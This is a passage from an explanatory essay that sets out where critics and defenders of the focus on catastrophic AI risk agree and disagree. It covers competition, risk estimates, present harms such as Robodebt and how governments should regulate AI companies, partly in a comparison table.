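Both camps want outsiders to check AI companies and blame competition for making the risks worse. Karpf endorses Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom. Researchers who work on general-purpose models also accept much of what Lazar and Nelson said. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which covers only technical research, calls technical solutions necessary but not sufficient. Carlini's comparison with a coal plant includes a third group of protesters, who want the electricity and deny that the plant hurts anyone. He thinks the people worried about soot and the people worried about the climate should be arguing with this third group instead of with each other.

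The remaining disagreements are fairly specific.

| Question | Critics of the focus | Defenders of the focus |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone estimate the chance of catastrophe well enough to act on it? | AlgorithmWatch: no, the figures are personal judgements | Hinton: yes, even a rough 10% is reason enough |
| What should people examine first? | Domino and Weedon: the effects on people's rights, and who is accountable | Amodei: what the most capable models can do |
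| Does fear of catastrophe draw attention away from present harm? | Bender and Hanna: yes, and companies encourage it | Carlini: it needn't, because people can work on both |
| How should governments control AI companies? | Karpf: enforce the law and hold them liable, without letting them design the rules | Amodei: require tests for a few extreme dangers, and block models that fail |

Research could narrow some of these gaps. For instance, nobody has yet traced how fear of catastrophe affects government and foundation budgets, though the experiments with headlines found no consistent effect on readers.

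Better risk estimates would not settle whether a person's rights can be traded against a small chance of saving many lives. Someone could accept Hinton's 10% estimate and still think that a government's first duty is to stop falsely accusing its own citizens of fraud, because it is doing that harm itself. Someone else could find Robodebt appalling and still spend the next dollar on reducing the risks from frontier models, because extinction would be permanent, while a court can order a refund.
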